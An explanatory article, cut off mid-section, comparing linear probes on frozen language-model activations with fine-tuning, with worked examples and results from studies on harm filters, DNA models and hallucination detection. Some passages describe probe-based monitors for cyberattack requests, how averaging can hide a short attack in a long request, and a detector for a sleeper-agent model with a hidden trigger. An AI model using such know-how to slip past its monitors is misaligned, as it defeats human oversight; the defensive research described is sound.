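# Frozen model representations as features for a classifier, compared with fine-tuning

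## What it means to read a frozen model instead of retraining it

A frozen-feature classifier is a small statistical model that sorts texts into categories using the internal numbers of a much larger language model, which is left unchanged. In fine-tuning, the main alternative, a developer continues to train the language model itself until it produces the category directly. Both methods start from a neural network that has already learned about language by predicting missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Developers use both for the same jobs, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, which words in a news story name a company, or whether someone is asking a chatbot for help with a crime. Most of the differences in accuracy, cost and reliability between the two methods come from what training changes.

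### From text to activations

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Every list has the same length, called the model's hidden size, which is commonly 4,096. At this stage, the list for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

The layers change that. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, and every layer makes two additions to the list at each position. An attention step adds a weighted mixture of information from other positions, so that "river" can affect the numbers for "bank". A feed-forward step then computes something further from the list at each position separately, and adds that too. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write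 the process as a running sum:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one token after one layer. A text of 100 tokens passing through 32 layers of width 4,096 produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. In chat models, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the activations at the last token can depend on the whole text. The visible output comes from the top layer. The activations from the other layers are intermediate results, which anyone who runs the model can save.

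By the data processing inequality from information theory, each layer of a network can only keep or lose information about its input, so an intermediate result cannot contain more about a text than the text does. But the form of the information improves from layer to layer, until a very simple classifier can pick out the category. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file hold at least as much information as the picture on a screen, but only the picture helps a person who must decide quickly whether to run.

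### From an activation to a decision

A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on frozen features, that is, on activations from a model whose weights do not change for the task. The simplest kind, the linear probe, is a weighted sum plus a constant:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of learned weights of the same length. The expression w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The constant b shifts the result up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z into the range from 0 to 1.

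Suppose activations had only three numbers, and a probe for harmful requests had weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −2.0) and constant b = −0.5. For a request with activations h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), multiplying each number by its weight gives 3.0, −0.5 and −1.0. These sum to 1.5, adding b gives 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73. For another request with h = (0.2, 1.0, 0.5), the same calculation gives −0.7 before the sigmoid and 0.33 after it.

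Training finds w and b from labelled examples. If a person labelled the first request harmful, its score should have been 1, so the score of 0.73 was 0.27 too low. A training step multiplies this shortfall by a small step size, then adds the result to b and the result times h to w. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become roughly (1.554, 0.473, −1.987), and the score for the same request rises from 0.73 to 0.76. Training repeats this over all the examples until the scores stop improving. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. For more than two categories, they give each category its own row of weights and replace the sigmoid with the softmax, which extends it to many categories.

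### How much of the model changes

Training a probe updates only the probe's weights, so the activation h stays the same for a given text. Fine-tuning also updates the weights of the layers that produce h, so the same text yields a different activation after an update.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, describe the result as the original weights plus a change with as many entries as the model has weights, so the developer has to store another full-sized model for each new task. A variant that uses fewer resources retrains only the last layers and keeps the earlier ones fixed.

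LoRA, which Hu and colleagues proposed, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training adjusts only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can merge BA into W, and can later subtract it to restore the original model.

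OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and 7.30 billion parameters, according to the architecture table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

| Method | What changes in the model | Trainable parameters | Relative to the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | nothing | 4,097 | 0.00006% |
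| LoRA, rank 8 | small additions in every layer | 4,194,304 | 0.06% |
| Retraining the last two layers | all weights in 2 of 32 layers | about 405 million | 5.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 7.30 billion | 100% |

The probe has one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, plus the constant. The LoRA figure follows the usual practice of Hu and colleagues, who adapt the "query" and "value" attention matrices in each layer. LoRA adds 65,536 parameters for each of these 64 matrices. All the fine-tuning methods also need a small output layer for the categories, which adds a few thousand parameters.

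The table lists the methods by how many parameters they train, which is a poor guide to how many layers' activations change. Retraining the last two layers adjusts almost a hundred times as many parameters as LoRA does, but leaves the activations in the first 30 layers exactly the same. LoRA's small additions start in the first layer and affect everything above it.

### A filter for harmful requests

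In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect when people ask a chatbot for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions for legitimate reasons.

The probes take their activations from one layer near the middle of the model. They receive one activation per token, but the filter must produce one output for the whole request, so the per-token values are combined by a rule called pooling. Mean pooling averages the token scores before the sigmoid. With a linear probe, averaging the activations instead gives the same result.

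Averaging token scores can hide a short attack in a long request. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token request spell out an attack and score +5 each, while the other 990 score −2, the mean is −1.93, which the sigmoid converts to 0.13. Max pooling keeps only the highest score, +5, and gives 0.99, but a single high-scoring token in a long, harmless document can then cause a false positive. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested combines the two methods by taking a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeping the highest of those averages. The layer, token positions, pooling method and classifier together make up the readout, and two readouts of the same frozen model can perform very differently.

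The filter also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a request. Say three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches two of the three harmful requests and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 cuts that rate to zero, and the filter still catches the same two harmful requests. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three harmful requests, with a false positive rate of 25%.

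AUROC, a common measure that needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example contains twelve such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in eleven, so the AUROC is 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A filter can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the false positive rate is 1%, then out of a million requests the filter blocks 9,990 harmless ones and at most 1,000 harmful ones. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted error, which gave the most weight to false alarms on requests unrelated to hacking.

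All such figures depend on the test data. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training examples. Out-of-distribution data differ from them systematically, such as a long document or a question in Thai given to a filter trained on short English questions. Kramár and colleagues trained on short requests and multi-turn conversations. They also tested on very long inputs, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks found by an automated search for weaknesses. The training data contained none of these.

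### From diagnostic tool to working classifier

In 2016, Alain and Bengio used linear probes to study image models, not to build a filter. They attached probes to successive layers and trained each one to predict the same categories as the whole network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, and they blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the network so that measuring would not change it. In ResNet-50, a well-known network for classifying photographs, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The probes were not needed to classify photographs, because the network already did that better.

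In language research, frozen features were in practical use by 2018. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) presented ELMo, a recurrent language model that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. They froze its weights, though in most cases only after training it further on text from the task's subject area. For each task, they then learned a weighted mixture of the model's three layers and fed it into a separate network. Later that year, in *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced a transformer meant mainly for full fine-tuning, and called the two approaches "feature-based" and "fine-tuning".

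The feature-based systems of those years often trained a substantial network on top of the frozen model. Devlin and colleagues, for example, used a two-layer recurrent network to find names in news text from BERT's frozen activations. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, compared feature extraction with fine-tuning for ELMo and BERT, and recommended adding many task parameters to a frozen model but few to a fine-tuned one. The extra parameters helped in their own name-finding test, where adding a recurrent network to the readout raised the F1 score of frozen ELMo features from 91.9 to 95.5 (F1 penalises both missed names and false ones).

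Since 2023, researchers have increasingly returned to small probes, now for practical tasks. A chatbot already computes its activations as it answers, so adding a probe takes very little extra computation. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave well until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in its instructions. The detector used a single direction in the activations, calculated by subtracting the average activation after a "no" from the average after a "yes" to questions like whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. None of those examples contained the trigger, but the detector still distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has since added probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini products.

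### Making a decision and studying the model

The thermometer and the filter can be the same formula with the same weights, but they need to be judged by different evidence. An engineer using the filter needs to know how many harmful requests it misses and how many harmless ones it stops, on traffic like the traffic it will meet. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the chatbot itself uses the information, and Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent detector on that ground.

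A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe of that kind can recover it from the activations. The model may still compute its answer without using that property. A researcher who wants to know whether the model uses it has to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

Practices that improve a probe used as a filter can make it less suitable for studying the model. Kramár and colleagues put hidden layers into many of their probes, trained them from many random starting points, and used the variation between runs to find probes that did better. This is sensible engineering for a filter, but it makes a study of the model harder to interpret, because an elaborate probe may compute the property itself from other clues in the activation. Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to prefer the simplest probe that will do, and to report how much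 the findings vary between random starting points. A probe that scores no better than chance is useless as a filter, but its score doesn't show that the model lacks the information, since a more flexible probe or one trained on another layer might have found it.

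## How much accuracy is lost on familiar data

On test data from the same source as the training data, a fine-tuned model usually beats a linear probe on the last layer of the same model left frozen. The margin ranges from under one point to more than forty. The gap can arise because the probe is too simple, or uses the wrong layer or tokens, and so misses a distinction that the activations contain. It can also arise because the activations lack the distinction, in which case only changing the model's weights can supply it.

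### Two ways to lose to fine-tuning

Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. The first is +1 if a film review's words are positive and −1 if they are negative. The second is +1 if the reviewer is sincere and −1 if the reviewer is sarcastic. The review is favourable when the two numbers have the same sign.

A linear probe cannot learn this rule. Giving (1, 1) and (−1, −1) positive scores before the sigmoid requires w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which add up to b > 0. Giving (1, −1) and (−1, 1) negative scores requires w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to b < 0, a contradiction. But a readout that multiplies the two numbers classifies every review correctly, with no change to the model. If the activations held only the first number, no readout could pick out the sarcastic reviews, and the developer would have to change the model.

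A classifier on frozen features can lose accuracy because the features lack useful information or because the readout fails to use information they contain. Fine-tuning can fix both problems, so we can't tell from its higher score which one it fixed. We can find out by training a better readout on the same frozen features, since any accuracy it adds must come from information that was already there. The readout gap is the part of fine-tuning's advantage that a better readout would remove.

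The test is less informative when it fails, since another readout might have succeeded. In principle, a large enough readout with enough labels could work out almost anything from the lowest layer's activations, because they identify every word of the text, but training it would amount to training a second language model. In practice, saying that features lack a distinction means that a modest readout cannot learn it from the available labels.

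Researchers do not always run this test. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a linear readout of frozen transformer layers on identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. It uses the difference between the two scores to measure what the model had to learn during fine-tuning, but some of that difference could be a readout gap.

The choice of layer can affect a probe's accuracy more than the probe's complexity does. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), which tested probes for false answers across 12 combinations of model and dataset, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network never changed the AUROC by more than 0.01. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines a detector of harmful requests that compares activations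 with a fixed direction at every layer and averages the results. Using a single layer instead raised its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74. Learning the direction from 2,000 examples, rather than subtracting one class average from the other, raised it to 0.81. However, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neural networks did significantly better than linear probes at scoring individual tokens.

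### How far a better readout can go

In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) tried to match fine-tuning without changing any of the model's weights. They used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer model trained to fill in blanked-out words, and 17 English datasets with between 2 and 14 categories. They developed their method on 11 of the datasets, mostly reviews, opinions and news topics, and held back the other six for a later check.

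They compared it with three kinds of fine-tuning: full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompt-based fine-tuning. Prompt-based fine-tuning also trains all the weights, but first turns the task into filling a blank. For example, the developer adds "It was ___" to a review and trains the model to prefer a word such as "great" or "terrible" in the blank. This reuses the skill the model learned in pretraining and needs no new output layer. Every method received the same training labels and the same extra labelled examples (usually 1,024) for choosing its settings.

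With 512 training labels, a linear probe on the last layer averaged 87.2% on the 11 development datasets, six points behind full fine-tuning at 93.2%. LoRA scored 93.4% and prompt-based fine-tuning 93.9%. Uddin and colleagues then improved the readout in steps:

- Adding a fill-in-the-blank prompt and reading the activation at the blank raised the probe to 90.1%.
- Reading the blank in 16 different prompts and at each of the top 12 layers, 192 activations in all, raised it to 92.5%.
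- The full method, with other classifiers and a procedure for choosing among them, reached 93.8%.

The 192-activation probe is a logistic regression, like the first probe, and it removes almost seven-eighths of the gap to full fine-tuning. The added prompts change both which activations the probe reads and what the frozen model computes. Another probe, which read 24 activations from the top 12 layers with no added prompt, scored 89.7%. So a better readout of the plain text recovered about two-fifths of the gap, and much of the rest depended on giving the model a more useful input.

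The full method reads the plain text and eight prompted versions of it at 12 layers, and pools the tokens in two ways, which gives 9 × 12 × 2 = 216 activations. It fits its classifiers with exact formulas instead of many small training steps. One of the simplest is ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X holds the features of one training example, y holds the labels, I is the identity matrix, and the constant λ keeps the weights small. Other classifiers use similarities between examples, or model each category as a cloud of points and assign each text to the category whose cloud fits it best. Some also use the probabilities that RoBERTa gives to words like "great" and "terrible" in the blank.

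This produces 113 candidate classifiers. To choose among them, the program divides the training examples into five parts, fits each classifier on four and scores it on the fifth. Depending on the scores, it keeps the best classifier, averages the top three, or averages all those within one standard error of the best. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the prompts and the program, but did not compute any of the weights.

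The next table gives the averages in points above or below full fine-tuning.

| Method | Development, 512 labels | Development, 8,192 labels | Held-out, 512 labels | Held-out, 8,192 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer probe | −6.0 | −3.3 | −7.2 | −4.8 |
| 24 activations, no prompt | −3.5 | −1.6 | −6.7 | −4.0 |
| One prompt, last layer | −3.1 | −2.1 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
| 16 prompts, 12 layers | −0.8 | −0.6 | −2.8 | −2.1 |
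| Full frozen method | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| LoRA | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.9 |

Frozen features compared less favourably on the held-out datasets, where reading 16 prompts at 12 layers gave no clear gain over reading one prompt at the last layer and did worse with 512 labels. The full method scored within about half a point of full fine-tuning and above LoRA. Prompt-based fine-tuning beat the full method by 0.5 points with 512 labels and by 1.3 points with 8,192.

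Uddin and colleagues conclude that most of the gap to full fine-tuning and LoRA on these tasks comes from how the classifier reads the frozen features. They suspect that prompt-based fine-tuning keeps its remaining lead because it changes the features themselves. They tried 27 further ideas, none of which helped. With 512 labels, the best classifier of each type reached about the same estimated accuracy, and only more labels or better prompts raised it, which is consistent with their suspicion but does not prove it.

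The lead on the development datasets is weak evidence because those datasets shaped the method. The researchers scored every version on the same test sets, and the average with 512 labels rose from 93.07% in the second version to 93.77% in the eighth. That rise is larger than the final lead over full fine-tuning, so the second version was slightly behind. The last change, which added more prompts, raised the average by 0.22 points on the development datasets but lowered it by 0.13 on the held-out ones.

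Six held-out datasets are too few to settle differences of this size. With 512 labels, the 90% confidence interval for the full frozen method's lead over full fine-tuning runs from −0.7 to +1.8 points. The only clear difference is its deficit against prompt-based fine-tuning with 8,192 labels, where the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.0 points. The frozen method trailed there despite the advantage of using up to 16 prompts, compared with one for prompt-based fine-tuning. Each prediction it makes takes 17 passes through RoBERTa, while a fine-tuned model needs one. With BERT-large instead of RoBERTa, it trailed full fine-tuning and LoRA by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

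Changing the training settings can also shift a fine-tuned model's score by well over half a point. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-parameter model to recognise unsafe prompts. At conventional learning rates, which set the size of each training step, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. When they chose both rates by the same search, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. Uddin and colleagues tried two learning rates for each method. Full fine-tuning did better with the lower one in 76 of 96 development runs, so an even lower rate might have raised its score.

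### DNA models and a gap that remained

*Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (Datta, Shatabda and Rahman, 2026) compares frozen features with LoRA on DNABERT-2, a language model that takes DNA sequences instead of text as input. Both versions averaged the activations over the whole sequence and passed the result to the same kind of small neural network, so they differed mainly in whether the model's own weights could change.

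| Task | Frozen features | LoRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters (where a cell starts reading a gene) | 94.8 | 97.2 | −2.4 |
| Promoters with a TATA sequence | 93.4 | 96.0 | −2.6 |
| Enhancers (which increase a gene's activity) | 59.5 | 54.1 | +5.4 |
| H3, a protein that packages DNA | 71.0 | 79.0 | −8.0 |
| Splice sites (where a cell cuts the copy of a gene) | 49.6 | 95.3 | −45.7 |

The promoter and splice-site scores are F1, and the other two are Matthews correlations, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

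The evidence for a promoter is spread throughout a sequence, for example in its overall composition, so averaging preserves it. A splice site depends on the exact letters at one place, which averaging over hundreds of letters can hide. Datta and colleagues therefore tried other ways to pool the activations, including the maximum and a mean of only the largest ones. These often helped. In two other DNA models, something other than the mean worked best on 13 of 18 tasks for HyenaDNA and 14 of 18 for the Nucleotide Transformer.

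Frozen features still scored well below fine-tuned models on splice sites. For HyenaDNA, the researchers used separate validation data to choose the best of ten readouts, which scored 0.53, compared with a published 0.96 for the fine-tuned model. The best readout of the Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.69, against a published 0.98. Choosing a different layer of that model made little difference.

The frozen models may still contain the information. When Datta and colleagues changed single letters of DNA, a probe that averaged only the five largest activations reacted 1.24 times as strongly as one that averaged all of them, so individual tokens hold some of the local evidence. None of the ten readouts learned which tokens to attend to, and the researchers acknowledge that a probe designed for individual tokens or short DNA patterns might recover more. LoRA reached 95.3 using the plain average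 over all tokens, so fine-tuning can make up for a crude readout by changing the features until the answer can be read from the average. A developer who sees only the two final scores can't tell whether this happened or the model learned something it had never represented.

### When the probe beats the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning can do worse than a probe on the frozen model, even though it starts from the same weights. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, trained classifiers to separate yes-no questions from questions with words such as "who" or "when" in seven languages. They used Glot500-m, a 12-layer model that covers 511 languages. They trained a probe, a small neural network, on each frozen layer, then fine-tuned the whole model with the same kind of network on top. They also trained simpler classifiers on counts of words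 and word pieces, weighted to favour rarer ones, instead of the model's activations.

| Language | Best word-count classifier | Best frozen layer | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4% | 85.7% | 74.1% |
| English | 83.6% | 97.3% | 91.8% |
| Finnish | 87.2% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Indonesian | 67.3% | 80.9% | 73.6% |
| Japanese | 64.1% | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| Korean | 73.6% | 76.4% | 91.1% |
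| Russian | 86.4% | 97.3% | 96.4% |

The probes beat the fine-tuned model in five languages but did worse in Japanese and Korean, by almost 15 points in Korean. In Arabic, a classifier based on word counts beat both. Arabic often marks a yes-no question with a separate word, *hal*, which such a classifier can detect directly. Averaging activations across the sentence makes that word harder to detect. A probe's win over a fine-tuned model therefore doesn't show that the task needs a language model.

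The smaller differences in this table mean little. Each language had at most about 200 test questions, so a score near 90% has a standard error of at least two points. The probe scores also come from the best of 12 layers, which favours the probes. Kokot and Poelman used a single learning rate for the layers they fine-tuned, and the results of Alderete and colleagues show how much the choice of learning rate can matter. Each language also had fewer than a thousand training questions, so the low fine-tuning scores for Arabic and Indonesian may be evidence of poor fine-tuning more than of good frozen features.

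### Detecting invented facts

Hallucinations are fluent statements by a language model that are false or that its sources do not support. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. For labels, they had Claude look up the names and other details in each answer on the web. Their linear probe scores each token using activations from a layer near the top of the model, and each name or date gets the highest score among its tokens. In a second version, they trained LoRA adapters in the layers below together with the probe, so the features could adjust to the task.

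LoRA improved detection in all five models tested. On long factual answers, it raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06, from 0.82–0.87 to 0.87–0.90. For Llama-3.3-70B, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct details, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented ones and the LoRA version caught 72%. On short trivia answers, the AUROC for the same model rose from 0.95 to 0.98.

Obeso and colleagues did not try a frozen readout that combined several layers, so part of this gain could be a readout gap. Label errors also limit both methods. When the researchers planted mistakes to test the labelling system, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct details.

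The additions also change what the model writes, unless training discourages it. Without a penalty for such changes, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. When Obeso and colleagues penalised changes to the model's next-word probabilities, the score was 71.2%. The AUROC was 0.890 with the penalty, 0.894 without it and 0.854 for the linear probe, so most of the gain over the linear probe needed only a slight change in the model's behaviour.

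Fine-tuning does not always make hallucinations easier to detect from a model's activations. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) examines models after LoRA and similar kinds of fine-tuning. Detectors that use only a model's output improved, but linear probes on its activations gave mixed results. Obeso and colleagues, by contrast, used the hallucination labels to train the weights.

The gap is larger for a related task, which is to check an answer against documents supplied with the question. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, trained several probes on the frozen activations of Qwen3-4B and also used LoRA to train the same model as a judge of the answers. On three kinds of text from RAGTruth, a set of answers with expert labels, the AUROC was:

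| Kind of answer | Best frozen probe | LoRA judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 88.0 | 93.5 | −5.5 |
| Summaries | 82.8 | 91.8 | −9.0 |
| Text written from data | 85.3 | 93.4 | −8.1 |

Scores differed by a similar amount between probes. On summaries, a probe that learned how much weight to give each token scored 82.8, and one based on decision trees scored 76.5. On PsiloQA, another dataset, where the task was to find the unsupported passages within an answer, the best probe and the LoRA judge ranked the text about equally well, at 76.0 and 75.8, but the passages the judge marked overlapped more with the labelled ones.

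Another of their results shows a readout gap. The task was to decide whether a document contains enough information to answer a question. The best probe reached 87.9 and the LoRA judge 95.7, but Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning reached 92.4 when the researchers just asked it. More than half of the probe's deficit relative to the LoRA judge therefore came from how the researchers used the frozen model, rather than from the model's inability to do the task.

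Asking the model works much less well when it has no document to check against. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether sentences in the models' own long answers contained hallucinations, and the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Training the models with LoRA to answer "yes" or "no" barely improved this, although probes on the same models did far better. A model can learn to compare an answer with a supplied document, but without one, its activations may hold signs of uncertainty that its yes-or-no answers don't reflect.

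### The number of labels and the kind of task

Uddin and colleagues found that the last-layer probe trailed full fine-tuning by the most when labels were scarcest. With 64 training labels, the probe averaged 77.3% on the development datasets and full fine-tuning averaged 87.8%. This gap of more than ten points fell to six points at 512 labels and about three at 8,192. The probe has over a thousand weights, and 64 examples are too few to determine which of them matter. Developers often expect frozen features to have their greatest advantage when labels are scarce, because a probe has few weights to learn, but these results support that only for good readouts.

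A prompt makes up for much of this shortage. With one prompt, the last-layer probe scored 86.5% at 64 labels, and the full frozen method scored 91.3%, three and a half points above full fine-tuning. With 16 labels per category and an equally small set for choosing settings, the full method's lead grew to 5.3 points on the development datasets and was 2.4 points on the held-out ones. Fine-tuning runs vary widely with so few examples, which partly explains the lead. Prompt-based fine-tuning gained as much from the prompts and stayed about half a point ahead of the frozen method on the development datasets at both label counts.

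More labels make a probe's estimates steadier and let it find distinctions that a comparison of averages misses. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, a linear probe trained on 100 examples pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the two class averages, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 or more. At 2,000 examples, the similarity had fallen to 0.32 or less. The gains soon shrink, however. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-8B predicted whether the model needed an outside tool, such as a search engine, with an AUROC of 0.82 with 90 labels, 0.91 with 450 and 0.93 with 900.

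Fine-tuning can make better use of a large set of labels because it also adjusts the features. On the held-out datasets of Uddin and colleagues, the full frozen method scored half a point higher than full fine-tuning with 512 labels and 0.4 points lower with 8,192. Their results do not show how much the gap would widen with hundreds of thousands of labels.

The accuracy lost depends more on the kind of task than on the number of labels. Frozen features come closest to fine-tuning when the evidence is spread through the text and pretraining has taught the model to represent it, as with the topic of a news story or the tone of a long review. With 512 labels on AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, Uddin and colleagues measured 90.1% accuracy for both their frozen method and full fine-tuning.

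Frozen features tend to fall further behind fine-tuning when one small detail decides the answer, or when the model has to compare particular parts of its input. Splice sites are the extreme case, and checking a summary against its source is a milder one. Grammar is another example. A single misplaced word can change the label in CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences, and all three kinds of fine-tuning beat the frozen method there with 512 labels or more. Pretraining on ordinary text gives a model little practice at judging sentences. Before any training on the task, the word RoBERTa chose for the blank gave the right label for only 45% of the CoLA sentences, while calling every sentence acceptable would have been right for 69%.

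## How each method fares on unfamiliar data

Fine-tuning usually outperforms a linear probe, but it can do worse when the test data differ systematically from the training data, because it can damage features that were already good for the new inputs. Researchers call this damage feature distortion. Probes can also do poorly on unfamiliar data. They can learn cues that hold only in the training set, and a probe that works well on short texts can fail almost completely on long ones.

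### A lead that reverses

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuned image classifiers can do worse than linear probes on unfamiliar data. They trained linear probes and fully fine-tuned models on six datasets, then tested them on ten sets of images that differed from the training images. In one test, models trained on sketches had to recognise the same kinds of object in photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, models trained on images of black bears and sloth bears had to recognise brown bears and polar bears as bears.

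On new images from the training source, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and the probe 82.9%. The probe did better on the ten shifted datasets, averaging 66.2% compared with 59.3% for fine-tuning.

| Training images | Test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.1, collected in almost the same way | 92.3% | 82.7% | −9.6 |
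| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories | ImageNetV2, collected in almost the same way | 71.5% | 69.7% | −1.8 |
| Entity-30, broad categories such as fruit | Other members of the same categories | 60.7% | 63.2% | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another photograph collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | +2.7 |
| Living-17, animals | Other varieties of the same animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | +4.4 |
| Satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | +4.6 |
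| ImageNet | Sketches | 40.5% | 46.4% | +5.9 |
| ImageNet | Photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong | 27.8% | 45.7% | +17.9 |
| ImageNet | Paintings, toys and other depictions | 52.4% | 70.6% | +18.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | +24.2 |

Three of the ten sets account for most of the average difference. The gap is largest on DomainNet, but that result is the least clear evidence for distortion, because the fine-tuned model did worse than the probe even on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images was too small. Without DomainNet, the probe's average lead on shifted images is five points.

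Fine-tuning for too long doesn't explain the result. In a separate check, the researchers used the shifted test images to choose the learning rate and when to stop training, which a developer could not do in practice. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the effect with a network of two linear layers. The first layer, B, turns an input x into features Bx. The second layer, v, called the head, turns the features into a prediction, v·Bx. Probing trains only the head, while fine-tuning trains both layers. Fine-tuning usually starts the head at random values because the pretrained model has no output layer for the new task.

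Suppose the network's prediction for a training example falls short of the correct value by an error e. One small step of training on the squared error then makes two changes:

- the head v changes in proportion to e × Bx
- the feature layer B changes in proportion to e × vxᵀ

The second change is built from the training input x. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, then xᵀu = 0, and the features Bu never change. But the head multiplies the features of every input, including those unlike the training data. Fine-tuning fits the head to the altered features of the training inputs, so it no longer fits inputs whose features stayed the same.

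An example with two inputs and one feature shows this. The correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂, and the feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Pretraining has already produced a perfect feature, with b = (1, 1). The head starts at v = 0.2. Every training example has x₂ = 0. One such example is the input (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1.

The network first predicts 0.2 for that input, an error of 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises v by 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08, to 0.28. It raises b₁ by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016, to 1.016, and leaves b₂ at 1 because x₂ is zero. Both increases raise the prediction. Training ends when v × b₁ = 1, with b₁ above 1 and v still below 1.

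The end point is easiest to find for gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. There v grows at the rate e × b₁ and b₁ grows at the rate e × v, so their squares grow equally fast:

d(v²)/dt = 2 × e × v × b₁ = d(b₁²)/dt

The difference v² − b₁² therefore keeps its starting value of 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. Combining this with v × b₁ = 1 gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.26. The network now correctly predicts v × b₁ = 1 for (1, 0). For the unfamiliar input (0, 1) it predicts v × b₂ ≈ 0.79 instead of 1, and for (1, 1) it predicts about 1.79 instead of 2.

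A linear probe keeps b at (1, 1), so the only head that fits the training data is v = 1, which is correct for every input.

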